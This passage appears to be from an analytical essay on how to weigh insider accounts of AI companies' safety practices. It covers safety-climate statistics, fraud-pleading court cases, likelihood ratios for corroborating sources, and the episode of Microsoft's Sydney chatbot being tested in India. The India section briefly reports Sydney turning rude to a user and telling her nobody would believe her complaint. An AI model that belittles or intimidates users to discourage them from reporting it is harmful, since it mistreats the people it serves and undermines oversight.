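Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, surveyed 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 plants in the metal, food, plastics and chemical industries, with an 88% response rate. Safety climate means the workers' shared view of how much priority managers really give to safety when it competes with speed or cost. One 16-item questionnaire asked about the plant's top management and another about the worker's direct supervisor. Over the next three months, observers watched each group at seven randomly chosen times and recorded how often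 people worked safely. Groups that rated their supervisors higher tended to work more safely, with a correlation of 0.38, so the questionnaires are an informative but loose guide to behaviour.

A plant's safety climate correlated only partly with that of its work groups (0.41). Zohar and Luria attribute the gap to supervisors' discretion. A company can have a sound written procedure while one supervisor tells his workers to ignore it whenever production falls behind. A worker in that group would report bad practice and a worker in the next group might report good practice, both truthfully.

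Studies like this one usually publish an intra-class correlation, which differs from ρ but is easily mistaken for it. Zohar and Luria give 0.22 for ratings of top management and 0.17 for ratings of supervisors. Each is a share of the variation in individual workers' answers. At 0.17, most of the variation in answers about supervisors was among people in the same group, who were rating the same supervisor. Researchers use the figure to decide whether members of a group agree enough to justify averaging their answers. In contrast, ρ leaves out differences between individuals and divides the variation among teams into a part within companies and a part between them. It would be zero if the teams in each company were no more alike than teams in different companies, even if the members of every team agreed perfectly.

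The published summary figures allow a rough estimate of ρ for these factories, although Zohar and Luria do not calculate one. Supervisor scores had a standard deviation of 0.72 across all 401 groups, and of 0.60 on average among groups in the same plant. The corresponding variances are 0.52 and 0.36, so differences between plants account for about 30% of the variation. Allowing for the uneven spread within plants lowers that share to a little over 20%. The correlation of 0.41 is consistent with this range. A plant's own score is the same for all its groups, so it can account only for differences between plants, and it accounts for 0.41², or 17%, of the variation among groups. The true ρ may be somewhat higher, because each group's average came from about ten workers, and chance differences in who was in the group count here as differences between groups.

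Zohar and Luria also found that, among groups whose safety climate differed from their plant's by at least one standard deviation, 84.2% scored higher than the plant. They infer that top managers more readily tolerate a supervisor who is stricter about safety than company policy than one who is laxer. If AI developers were similar, an insider with an unusual team would more often come from an unusually careful one, and her account would make the company look more careful than it is. But the result is hard to reconcile with the average scores, which were lower for groups (3.37 out of 5) than for plants (3.69), so it needs confirming on another sample.

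Hospital research also finds large differences inside organisations. Deilkås and Hofoss (2010), in *Patient safety culture lives in departments and wards*, surveyed 1,400 staff at a 500-bed Norwegian university hospital. Safety culture scores varied considerably between departments, and more between wards within departments. A nurse's account of her ward would therefore have been an uncertain guide even to other wards in her department. But the study can't be used to estimate ρ, because that also requires data on differences between hospitals.

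None of these studies covers an AI developer. ρ could be lower at an AI company, because its research, security and product teams do more varied work than production groups in a factory, or higher, because those teams may rely on the same AI models and test software. The value of 0.2 is therefore only an illustration for AI developers, and applying the model to a particular one requires looking at how that company runs.

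### What makes teams alike

Teams become more alike when something outside them determines how they work. If one board reviews every launch, or one evaluation pipeline (a fixed series of automated tests) runs on every model, teams have little room to differ in that respect. In the statistical model, σ² falls, and ρ rises as long as companies differ in how strict their boards and tests are.

Even within one company, ρ also depends on the practice. Every product built on an OpenAI model inherits the results of the data filtering and dangerous-capability tests that Rosie Campbell listed. A tester who saw colleagues cut those tests short would know something important about all of those products, including ones whose teams she had never met. How quickly a team responds to reports of misuse after launch depends more on the individual team, so her experience of one would be a weaker guide to others.

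An insider who took part in the shared process does not need to generalise from her own team, because she knows first-hand how the process ran. But she may not know whether it covered the case in question. According to Campbell, the joint Deployment Safety Board had not yet evaluated the version of GPT-4 that Microsoft deployed in India. A board member who accurately described the board's reviews as thorough would still have been wrong to conclude that every deployment had gone through one.

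Teams may also share a practice because executives ordered it. If a chief executive tells all teams to halve their testing time, an employee who received the order has evidence of what every team was told, but less evidence of what the other teams did. Some managers will obey at once and others will quietly carry on as before, so the order is better evidence of company policy than of practice.

Zohar and Luria tested whether rules and clear priorities make groups more alike. Groups differed less in plants where workers described their jobs as more tightly governed by procedure (a correlation of −0.24) and in plants where workers agreed more closely about top management's priorities (−0.19). They differed least in plants with both. Zohar and Luria report these correlations as statistically significant, but with only 36 plants, correlations this small could easily arise by chance. The results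 therefore add only modest support to an idea that was already plausible.

One team's practice tends to reveal less about another's when the other team is in an acquired unit, a partner company or a separate office. A company that buys a smaller developer also gets its managers, tools and habits, and may take years to replace them. An insider's account of the parent company's older teams is a poor guide to the new unit, at least until the parent has moved it onto common systems. Distant offices may have their own managers and be subject to different laws. Need-to-know restrictions such as OpenAI's tenting could also make teams differ, because teams that aren't allowed to discuss their work can't copy good habits from each other or notice bad ones.

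A partner is a separate company, and its teams do not share the insider's company effect. In the model, a team at OpenAI and a team at Microsoft have only the industry average in common, so one gets zero weight in predicting the other. In reality, they are linked by whatever the two companies did together, such as the joint board, the transfer of a model, or a safety requirement in their contract. An OpenAI employee's account of her own team is therefore almost no evidence of how Microsoft ran Bing, unless it concerns one of those links.

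### Fraud suits that reach past the sites the plaintiff knows

American courts have had to decide what an insider must offer to accuse a whole company. The False Claims Act lets a private person, called a relator, sue a company on the government's behalf for billing the government falsely. A relator may have worked at only one of a company's dozens of clinics. Rule 9(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone who alleges fraud to state the circumstances "with particularity", and nobody could do that for every bill at every clinic.

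Courts have responded with a compromise, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York sets out in *United States of America v. Fresenius Vascular Care, Inc* (2024). The relator has to describe only representative examples in detail, but she must also allege facts that support a reasonable inference that the fraud was widespread. The court took this test from decisions elsewhere because courts in its own circuit had not squarely settled the matter.

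Part of a suit by three former employees of SouthernCare, a hospice company, failed on the second requirement. Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for older people, pays for hospice care only when doctors certify that a patient probably has no more than six months to live. In *United States ex rel. Woods v. SouthernCare, Inc* (2013), before the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, the three alleged that the company was billing for patients who did not qualify. They gave dates, patients' initials and identification numbers. The doctor who signed one patient's form had not examined that patient for more than twenty years. The judge found the examples detailed enough and let the local claims proceed, but only for the period after September 2008, because an earlier settlement covered the years before.

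The relators claimed knowledge of four offices, all in Mississippi, while SouthernCare had about 99 locations in 15 states. For the rest of the company, they relied mainly on having seen so many cases that "they feel the fraud is systematic and widespread". They mentioned that employees were told patients with a life-threatening illness could qualify, but did not allege that this statement came from head office or that other locations acted on it. One relator added that the corporate office had announced quotas. The judge ruled that this was not enough by itself and dismissed the claims about all other locations. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the relators could try to add those claims again if discovery (the pretrial exchange of evidence) produced more evidence.

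A reader who didn't have to decide a lawsuit could have generalized a little further than the judge did. With ρ at 0.2, the model gives four offices a weight of 0.50. The weight should be lower if one regional manager ran all four, because they would then count as fewer than four separate teams. Two other relators had also brought similar suits against SouthernCare in Alabama. The government joined those suits, and the company settled them in January 2009. A settlement does not establish fraud, but if the suits concerned other offices, they made it more likely that the problem extended beyond Mississippi. The judge considered the settlement only as a bar to claims about the years it covered.

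A New York court dismissed the nationwide claims in *Pepe v. Fresenius* after more than ten years of litigation, according to Arnold & Porter's *No Details?* (2024). John Pepe and Richard Sherman were kidney specialists at hospitals in New York and New Jersey. They had never been employees of the company they sued, which ran 66 clinics in about 25 states and Puerto Rico. They alleged that the clinics kept bringing dialysis patients back for procedures that the patients did not need and their own doctors had not requested. They gave six patients as examples. Doctors from a single practice had treated five of them at one New York centre, and the sixth had gone to a centre in New Jersey.

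To connect these patients to the other clinics, the two doctors pointed to a video on the company's website that demonstrated a one-minute examination. They argued that clinics throughout the country used this examination to justify unnecessary procedures, but they had only three examples, all from New York. They also showed that many of the company's physicians ranked near the top of their state and specialty for Medicare services. The court rejected both arguments because a video's availability does not show who follows it, and high payments can be legitimate. The complaint also failed to connect the scheme to specific bills. The federal government had taken over the federal claims about New York, so the dismissal did not clear the company of the doctors' allegations there.

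The New York court also explained why other relators had succeeded. One was a former employee who knew the company's nationwide computer system for billing Medicare. Another alleged that his company had programmed the same false charges into its billing software everywhere, and described conversations with employees in other states. A pharmacist who had worked in Kmart stores in different states alleged that head office controlled billing. In a suit against the drug company Gilead, a sales representative said the company had presented its schemes at general training sessions for staff from several regions. The pharmacist had seen more than one site, while the others could point to a common cause, such as the software or the training. An employee of an AI developer may have similar evidence from working in two offices or from knowing the test software that every team has to use.

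### A central policy or a few rogue staff

A common cause can matter more than the number of sites, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit found in *United States ex rel. Heath v. AT&T, Inc.* (2015). Todd Heath ran a business that checked telephone bills for improper charges, so he too was an outsider. The federal E-Rate programme subsidises telephone and internet services for schools and libraries, and requires suppliers to offer them the lowest price that similar customers pay. In 2008 Heath sued Wisconsin Bell, a subsidiary of AT&T, for overcharging Wisconsin school districts while its sales staff denied that a cheaper state contract existed.

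In 2011 he filed a second suit against AT&T and 19 of its subsidiaries. He alleged that head office had never trained its sales staff in the lowest-price rule, and that they overcharged schools across the country from 1997 to 2009 as a result. AT&T replied that the second suit repeated the first, which the law does not allow while the first is pending. It argued that anyone who read the Wisconsin complaint would naturally have looked at the other subsidiaries too, so it was treating misconduct in one part of the company as a reason to suspect the rest.

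The appeal court rejected this. It read the Wisconsin complaint as describing rogue staff at one subsidiary, and wrote that "A single broken branch does not mean that the entire tree is diseased." The remark was about whether the first suit had put the government on notice of a national scheme, but it is also a good statement of the difficulty with the third premise. The court said that more was needed to connect a subsidiary's conduct to the parent's, but it did not treat the subsidiary's conduct as irrelevant.

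Heath offered more evidence in the second complaint. He attached AT&T's training materials, which he said left the rule out even after a 2004 agreement with the regulator had required the company to improve its compliance. He also cited an audit that had found at least $2.8 million in overcharges to Detroit's public schools between 2005 and 2010. The court held that this satisfied Rule 9(b) and did not require samples of individual bills. A course that omits a rule affects everyone who takes it, so the training materials were evidence about the company effect itself. The Detroit audit suggested that the omission had led to overcharging in a second state, as expected. An AI developer's instructions to its testers could be similar evidence if an insider could show that every team received them.

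None of these rulings decided whether the fraud was widespread. At this stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support the inference. Heath's complaint passed although nobody had proved that AT&T overcharged schools nationally, and SouthernCare's other offices may have been just as bad as the four in Mississippi. As *City of Livonia v. Boeing* showed, a complaint can survive at first and then fail when lawyers question its source. Besides promoting accuracy, Rule 9(b) protects defendants from damaging accusations and nuisance suits, and gives them enough detail to prepare a reply. A court may therefore demand more to let a claim proceed than a reader needs to become suspicious.

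### The insider with narrow access

The test can be hard on honest people. A hospice nurse sees the patients at her own office, but the company holds the records of patients at its other offices. The more strictly a company separates its staff, the less each of them can say about the rest of the company. A company that ran the same fraud at 99 locations might therefore face a suit covering only four of them.

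Courts have partly allowed for this. The Mississippi judge left the relators free to return with more evidence, although discovery about four offices may not reveal much about the other 95. The New York court noted that a relator may rely on "information and belief" when only the company knows the facts, if she offers specific facts that support a strong inference of fraud. Some courts also accept examples more readily. Best Lawyers reports that in a Tennessee hospice case against Curo, the court found representative samples sufficient for a scheme that allegedly covered scores of facilities.

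The objection raises a serious concern about who gets a hearing, but it does not strengthen the insider's evidence. She has nothing to report about other offices because she lacked access to them, and that would be true whether those offices were honest or corrupt.

A related dispute concerns insiders who know how a scheme works but never saw the bills. *Justices Pass On FCA Suit Alleging Quest Diagnostics Fraud* (Riggall, 2026) describes a suit by Barbara Senters, who was a compliance officer at the medical testing company Quest Diagnostics. She alleged that Quest's sales staff put together panels of tests, that doctors ordered them without knowing everything they included, and that Quest then billed Medicare for each test separately. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for her region, upheld the dismissal of her suit. It required her to give details of a representative false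 bill, or to have seen one submitted or helped submit one. She lacked access to another department's work, whereas the SouthernCare relators lacked access to other offices.

In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, her lawyers, Moore, Hall and colleagues (2025), asked the Supreme Court to review her case. They counted six federal circuits that let a relator infer the false bills from reliable evidence of the scheme, three that require first-hand knowledge of bills the company actually submitted, and three that generally require the details of a specific bill. That is her side's count, and Tenet Healthcare, the defendant in a parallel case, denies that the circuits are divided, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Passes on Bid to Revive Tenet Whistleblowers’ Suit* (2026).

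The Supreme Court declined to hear the Tenet case on 12 January 2026. It declined Senters on 30 March, according to SCOTUSblog's *United States and Georgia, ex rel. Senters v. Quest Diagnostics Inc* (2026). It had already refused three petitions on the same question in October 2022, according to Bradley's *Supreme Court Declines to Clarify FCA Pleading Standard* (2022). These refusals do not endorse the lower courts' reasoning. If her lawyers' count is right, a compliance officer with the same knowledge could proceed with her suit in one part of the country but have it dismissed at the outset in another.

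Readers can treat an insider account as partial evidence for a company-wide claim, raising their estimate a little if the insider saw one team, and more if the insider saw several or knows of a cause that the teams share. Rosie Campbell had worked on both API safety and policy research at OpenAI, so if ρ is 0.2, the model would give her experience a weight of 0.33 instead of the 0.20 for a single team. But she saw the two teams at different times, while the company was growing fast, so her earlier experience is a weaker guide to how OpenAI worked when she left.

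## When a second source adds evidence, and when it repeats the first

Readers who are unsure about an insider's account often look for someone else who agrees with it. A second account can corroborate the first, making its claim more probable, only if the second person had some way of finding out other than from the first person.

The likelihood ratio, which earlier measured the cost of doubtful access, also shows how accounts combine. The reader multiplies the odds on the claim by the ratio of each new piece of evidence:

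odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. A former employee then says it is true. She would say so with probability 0.8 if it was true and 0.2 if it was false, so her report has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. If a second, equally reliable former employee watched the same events himself and gives the same account, the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. But if he is only repeating what she told him, he would say the same thing whether she was right or wrong, so his report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 50%.

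Readers rarely know for certain which kind of second source they have. If there is a chance c that he is relaying her account, and he otherwise reports independently, the ratio for his report, given hers, is:

(c + (1 − c) × 0.8) / (c + (1 − c) × 0.2)

| Chance that the second source relays the first | Ratio of the second report | Probability after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 80% |
| 10% | 2.9 | 75% |
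| 25% | 2.1 | 68% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 50% |

An even chance of relaying removes two-thirds of the gain, so it is well worth asking the second source how he found out.

Sources are independent if their errors have no common cause, whether or not they know each other. Two close friends may be independent if they sat in different meetings, but strangers who read the same email are not.

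### Several people, one source

In circular reporting, a claim spreads from one source to several others, who then seem to confirm it. This can easily happen inside a company without anyone lying. For example, an engineer writes in an internal channel that a partner has skipped a safety review. Fifty colleagues read the message, and five of them later leave and describe the incident to journalists. Each believes the claim, and none knows that the others have spoken.

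Suppose the engineer would have written the message with probability 0.8 if the partner had skipped the review and 0.2 if it hadn't. Seeing the message itself would raise a reader's estimate that the partner skipped the review from 20% to 50%. The five accounts can at most prove that the message existed, so they cannot justify an estimate above 50%. A reader who mistakenly treats them as independent, each with a ratio of 4, multiplies the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, and reaches 99.6%.

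One former employee might have invented or misremembered the message, but five are very unlikely to have done so separately. Their agreement supports the first premise, that the insider reports sincerely and accurately, but doesn't show whether the engineer was right.

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo at the Musk trial shows how one witness can look like several. According to The Mendocino Voice, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, the expert on non-profits, said that a board cannot accept such conduct, but he only assumed Molo's version of events, so his opinion adds no evidence about whether they happened. Sutskever's memo also covered a dispute over this model and the safety board, but his screenshots came from Murati. Murati also gave the sworn statement that Harrison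 Dupré describes, about lawyers supposedly clearing a new model to skip the board, which probably concerns the same episode. The lawyer's allegation, the expert's opinion, the memo and the deposition may therefore all rest on one witness.

### The test of GPT-4 in India

The claim about India that Campbell repeated in court has three parts: Microsoft ran a chatbot in Bing for users in India in 2022, the chatbot used GPT-4 before OpenAI had released it, and the joint Deployment Safety Board had not approved this beforehand. Most of the sources could know about only one or two of these parts.

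The earliest evidence came from customers. On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta used Microsoft's support forum to post an exchange with a chatbot called Sydney. Mollman (2023) recounts in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that the chatbot turned rude after she compared it to a robot, and that when she threatened to report it, it replied that no one would believe her. Semafor quotes another user who wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely.

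Gupta knew first-hand what had appeared on her screen, but she could not have known which model had produced it or who had approved the test. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but a later conversation gives good reason to think they were. In February 2023 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a similarly disturbing exchange with the new Bing, which called itself Sydney. Gupta had posted almost three months earlier, so she cannot have copied him, and Microsoft later confirmed that Sydney was its own codename. A hoaxer would have needed a lot of luck to get both the name and the manner right. Her post and Roose's conversation are independent, and together they strongly support the first part of the claim.

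The people who then publicised her post added no further evidence. Ben Schmidt, who worked at the data company Nomic, noticed the post and wrote about it. The AI researcher Gary Marcus wrote about it later, after first suspecting a hoax and then deciding it wasn't one. Both were pointing to the same forum page.

Microsoft responded that February, when spokesperson Caitlin Roulston told the Verge that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which the company had begun testing in India in late 2020. Semafor and Futurism received similar statements. Al-Sibai's Futurism article, *Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It*, quotes the company as dating the start to "more than a year ago". The three reports make it certain that Microsoft gave this explanation, but they don't make the explanation more complete.

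Microsoft had better access to the facts than anyone else, and its statement settles that it was testing a chatbot in India. The statement is ambiguous about whether the chatbot used GPT-4. The chatbot may well have started on earlier models in 2020 and moved to a newer one by the time Gupta used it. A reader in 2023 could easily have concluded that GPT-4 was not involved, although Microsoft had not explicitly said so.

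Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, was the first insider to raise the matter publicly. He told the New York Times in June 2024 that the Indian test had gone ahead without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, this was his only specific complaint in the article. Platformer describes it as a belief among some staff that Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without testing it properly.

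Kokotajlo could know first-hand what his colleagues believed. To know which model Microsoft was running, or what the joint board had decided, he would have needed to see a document or hear from someone involved. The number of employees who believed the claim is weak evidence, because they may all have read the same message or heard the same rumour. Some may first have learned of Sydney's use in India from the press. The wording also changed as people repeated the claim. A missing approval from the joint board is a narrower failing than a lack of proper testing, since Microsoft might have tested the chatbot by itself.

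On the same day, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risk, so their signatures do not corroborate what Kokotajlo had said about India. But the letter does affect how to read his account. Platformer found the allegations thin but pointed out that the agreements might explain why. If insiders could not give details even of things they knew well, the lack of detail is only slight evidence against the allegations.

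Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied to the New York Times that the tests in India had involved GPT-4, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The company later confirmed that they had.

Two further accounts came from OpenAI's former directors. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a summary of Keach Hagey's book, reports that board members discovered Altman had not told them about the test. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described in the New Yorker how one director, Tasha McCauley, learned of it. According to Madhyamam Online's summary, someone mentioned the test to her informally after a board meeting at which Altman had said nothing about it.

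McCauley knows first-hand that she was at the meeting, that Altman didn't mention the search engine test in India there, and that somebody told her about it afterwards. She relied on that person for what she knew about the test itself. Hagey's version and the New Yorker's may both go back to McCauley or her fellow directors, so they should not count as two separate confirmations. Farrow and Marantz's more than 100 interviews add little support, because they were for an investigation of Altman's whole career and only a few of those people are likely to have known about the test.

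The New Yorker also quoted Jacob Hilton, a researcher, who said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored". He could observe how the people around him reacted, but this is weak evidence that nobody anywhere in OpenAI took it up, because in a company with specialised teams, executives could have complained to Microsoft without telling the researchers. His remark is evidence about the aftermath and assumes that the incident took place.

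Campbell's testimony in May 2026 was the last of these accounts. She was under oath, which gave her a reason to be careful but no additional access. The basis for her account is unknown, and the story had been in the press for almost two years, so her ratio may be close to 1. She stated the third part of the claim precisely, saying that the deployment came before the board had evaluated the model, which allows for the possibility that the board evaluated it later.

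### When Microsoft changed its account

Microsoft's denial still stood on 4 June 2024, when the New York Times article appeared and Platformer commented on it. Madhyamam Online, writing in April 2026, puts the confirmation after the New Yorker's investigation. If that is right, Microsoft stood by a false statement for 22 months.

This order is open to doubt. Madhyamam Online was summarising another publication's long article, and a summary can easily present an event the article mentions as a response to the article. Its account is also loose elsewhere. It reports that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test, but also that OpenAI's leadership did not know of the test at the time. Both can be true only if the advice came from more junior staff who did not tell their superiors. Microsoft also had a strong reason to check its records in June 2024, when the New York Times printed its denial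 beside a former employee's claim. The reversal may therefore have followed that article, perhaps quite soon. It certainly came after 4 June 2024 and no later than April 2026.

The date of Microsoft's confirmation matters for the accounts in between. If Microsoft confirmed the test in 2024, Hagey's readers, the New Yorker's interviewees and Campbell could all have learned from the newspapers that the test used GPT-4. If it confirmed the test only in 2026, McCauley and Hilton were contradicting a standing denial, and the confirmation shows they were right. The confirmation carries about the same weight in either case, because it rests on Microsoft's knowledge of its own product.

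### Denials, silence and admissions

A company that denies a damaging claim may be telling the truth, lying, or mistaken about its own work. It can be mistaken because the spokesman who issues the denial did not do the work himself, and the people he asks may not know the answer either.

When users complained about Sydney on a Microsoft forum, the customer service representative who answered did not understand the complaints and asked whether this was "a Bing issue", Semafor reports. Three months later Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services, wrote that users in several markets had tried Sydney for a year and that there had been "literally zero negative feedback" of this kind, although Gupta's complaint was already on Microsoft's own website. He later conceded that his team's analysis seemed to have overlooked some complaints.

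Some invented figures show how much this kind of ignorance matters. Suppose a spokesman would deny a false claim with probability 0.9. If the claim is true, there is a 0.4 chance that the people he asks don't know, in which case he also denies it with probability 0.9. If they do know, he still denies it with probability 0.3.

- denial if the claim is true: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54
- denial if the claim is false: 0.9

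The ratio is 0.6, so the denial lowers a reader's estimate from 50% to about 38%. If the spokesman never knowingly lied, the first figure would fall to 0.36 and the ratio to 0.4, but the estimate would still be about 29%. An honest company's denial is therefore weak evidence when the company is poorly informed about itself. A denial deserves more weight if the spokesman can say who checked and what they looked at.

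These reports don't show whether Shaw was misinformed or was misleading the newspaper. An honest mistake is somewhat more plausible, because staff at OpenAI, a partner, could have contradicted him, which made a deliberate lie riskier. But a lie is still possible.

A company's silence is usually weaker evidence than a denial. When Fortune asked about Gupta's exchange, Microsoft did not comment on it and pointed to a blog post in which a vice president, Jordi Ribas, conceded that long chats could produce answers in an unintended tone. Microsoft would have had some reason to say so if the exchange had been forged, but companies often decline to discuss individual complaints. If the probability of Microsoft staying silent was 0.8 for a genuine exchange and 0.5 for a forged one, the likelihood ratio in favor of a genuine exchange is only 1.6.

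Altman's silence at the board meeting is different, because nobody had asked him a question. He would not have mentioned a test if there had been none, so his silence cannot be evidence that the test happened. Once other evidence has established the test, his silence may be evidence about his candour with the board, provided that he knew about the test at the time. Madhyamam Online's statement that OpenAI's leadership had not been informed is a reason to doubt that he did.

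Admissions are usually much stronger than denials. They cost the company something, and the company can consult records that outsiders cannot see. It might admit a true claim with probability 0.2 and a false one, through some muddle, with probability 0.002, which gives a ratio of 100. The following example applies these invented ratios to the claim that the Indian test used GPT-4, starting at 20%:

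| Evidence, in order | Ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's second-hand report | 3 | 43% |
| Microsoft's denial | 0.6 | 31% |
| Microsoft's confirmation | 100 | 98% |
| A further independent insider | 4 | 99% |

The confirmation provides nearly all the evidence. A fully independent insider who spoke afterwards would add about a point, and one who had read about it in the newspaper would add nothing.

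However, a company's admission is evidence only for what it concedes, and companies have an interest in conceding no more than they must, so the exact wording matters. According to Madhyamam Online, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. That covers the first two parts of the claim but does not mention the board. The claim that there was no prior approval still depends mainly on people from OpenAI. They may have had a common source, and it was easier for them to blame a partner than their own company. OpenAI's lawyers did not challenge Campbell's statement about the lack of approval, but they had little reason to defend Microsoft's conduct to a jury that was judging OpenAI's.

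The third part is nevertheless probably true. Kokotajlo, the New Yorker and Campbell all described the same omission. Because they were right about the model despite Microsoft's denial, their shared source is more credible on the approval too. Microsoft and OpenAI could also easily refute the claim if it were false. In a paper for the UK AI Safety Summit in 2023, Microsoft said that its teams and OpenAI's prepare "detailed artefacts" for each review by the joint board, recording how they identified, measured and managed the risks. A set of these dated before the Indian test would settle the matter in Microsoft's favour.

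### From one deployment to a habit

This evidence makes it very likely that one partner tested one unreleased model on users in one country, and likely that it did so without the required approval. The confirmation is much weaker evidence that OpenAI habitually bypassed its safety reviews, a broader claim that critics of the company have sometimes used the episode to support.

The public hears about missed reviews but seldom about completed ones. Suppose a careless developer skips the review for half of its deployments and a careful one skips it for 5%. If an investigator picked one deployment at random and found that it had skipped the review, the ratio in favour of carelessness would be 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. The Indian test, however, became known because something had gone wrong, not through a random pick. If each developer makes ten deployments, the chance of at least one skipped review is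 99.9% for the careless developer and 40% for the careful one, so learning that at least one review was skipped favours carelessness by a ratio of only 2.5. A reader who began at even odds would then put the probability of carelessness at 71%, compared with 91% after the random pick.

Microsoft ran the test without the review, so although the model was OpenAI's, the episode is little evidence of how OpenAI's own teams behave. If OpenAI did advise against the test, the episode counts slightly in favour of the people who gave that advice. Lokmat Times repeated a similar Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to go slow on putting its AI into Bing. That warning concerned the wider launch of the chatbot, so it does not confirm what anyone said about India.

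The rule may have been unclear. In its 2023 paper, Microsoft said the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and that a model which crossed them needed a review before its "first release or downstream deployment". Microsoft also dated the board's processes to 2021, so it cannot say the Indian test happened before any process existed. But staff might have disagreed in good faith about whether a limited trial inside an existing product was a deployment. If so, the companies drafted the rule badly, which is a real fault but a different one from ignoring a clear rule.

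Microsoft also wrote that the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. This is weak evidence that the reviews were thorough, because a careless company would have told the British government much the same as a careful one. The statement may still be true, since the board could have reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test and before the public release. Readers of the paper would have learned that the process existed and that the companies had used it, but not that GPT-4 had already reached users in India.

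Separate episodes with separate witnesses would be better evidence of a habit. Two possible examples are Hagey's account of the GPT-4 changes that Altman wrongly said the joint committee had approved, and the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. Both make a general problem more probable, since they involve OpenAI's chief executive and come from people with some direct knowledge. But both mainly concern what Altman told colleagues about the reviews. In the first, the committee had evidently been reviewing changes and had not approved them automatically, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the process was a sham.

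To measure how often OpenAI or Microsoft bypassed the board, someone would need a list of every deployment that required a review, with the dates of its review and launch. Insiders cannot produce that list by recalling more incidents. A former member of the board's staff who had kept its calendar could come close.

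## Internal documents about work the insider did not do

An insider can copy a document without having done the work it describes. If a colleague tells her that a safety test failed, her listeners depend on his reading of the results and her memory of the conversation, but if she hands over his written report, they can read his words themselves. Her job, memory and opinion of the company then matter much less. She still has to establish that the document came from the company and that nobody altered it.

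The three premises still apply, but the first two are now that the document's author reported accurately and was in a position to know. The document's subject determines how much of the company it covers, so a report on tests at five offices is evidence about those five even if the leaker worked in a sixth. If Bishnujee Singh had produced copies of the alleged Boeing messages, and Boeing had accepted them as genuine, it would hardly have mattered which aircraft he worked on.

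If a company disputes a document's origin, the file's metadata (the record of who created it, when, and who changed it) can help. Someone who forges a document can also forge the metadata, so it is better to compare the document with the company's copy or ask the author. Even a genuine document may be wrong. A researcher's slide is strong evidence of what he told his colleagues, but whether he was right depends on how he did the research.

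### Frances Haugen and the Instagram research

Frances Haugen joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2019. She was lead product manager for civic misinformation and later worked on counter-espionage, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), the official record of her testimony on 5 October 2021. By then she had given Congress internal documents, and the Wall Street Journal had also based articles on some of them. The documents included studies of how teenagers felt about Instagram, which Facebook owns.

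Haugen had no part in those studies. She told the senators, "I did not work directly on anything involving teen mental health", and said the research was "freely available to anyone in the company". A need-to-know restriction such as OpenAI's tenting might have kept her from seeing it. She said she knew only the documents she had read and could not say what Facebook's other research showed.

Facebook's main objection to Frances Haugen's testimony concerned the job she had held there. During the hearing, its spokesman Andy Stone tweeted that she "did not work on child safety or Instagram" and had no direct knowledge of the topic from her work, as quoted in Slashdot's *Former Facebook Staffers React to Company's Unapologetic Response to Whistleblower*. A longer statement, quoted in East Idaho News' *Facebook whistleblower testifies company ‘is operating in the shadows’*, added that she had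 worked there for less than two years, had no direct reports and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives.

All of this may be true, and Haugen had volunteered the most important part herself. It is a good reason to discount her opinions about how Facebook's leaders made decisions. She told the senators that Facebook "consistently" resolved conflicts between profit and safety in favour of profit, which is a claim about meetings that, according to Facebook, she did not attend. But the objection does not affect what the researchers had written about Instagram, which would have been the same whoever copied it, or what she saw in her own job, for example that her counter-espionage team could handle only a third of the cases it knew about.

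Samidh Chakrabarti, who founded Facebook's Civic Integrity team, replied that he had been there for over six years, had numerous direct reports and had led many meetings with top executives. Vice reports that he endorsed Frances Haugen's views on regulating algorithms and opening up research. His support helps answer the complaint that she was too junior to have sound opinions on policy, but it adds no evidence about teenagers.

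### Whether the critics misread the research

Facebook also objected that journalists had misread the studies, a claim that has to be judged on what the studies contain. Raychoudhury (2021), the company's head of research, made the argument on 26 September in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*. Three days later Facebook published two of the slide decks with its own annotations, which confirmed that the decks were genuine.

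The most quoted finding comes from a survey in six countries that Instagram staff shared internally in November 2019. One slide had the headline "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Facebook explains in its annotations how the survey worked:

- Each person answered yes-or-no questions about six randomly chosen problems, such as poor body image, loneliness or trouble sleeping. The questions asked whether they had experienced the problem anywhere in the past 30 days, not only on Instagram.
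- Anyone who said yes to at least one got follow-up questions about one of those problems.
- The follow-up asked how Instagram had affected the problem, with five possible answers from "a lot better" to "a lot worse".

Fewer than 150 teenage girls in the six countries answered the follow-up on body image. Raychoudhury reports that 22% of them said Instagram made things better and 45.5% said it had no impact, leaving 32.5% who said it made things worse. The "one in three" is a share of the girls who already reported a body image problem. If half of all girls had reported one, about one girl in six would have said Instagram made it worse. Even for the girls who reported a problem, a random sample of 150 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 40%, and this sample was smaller and not random.

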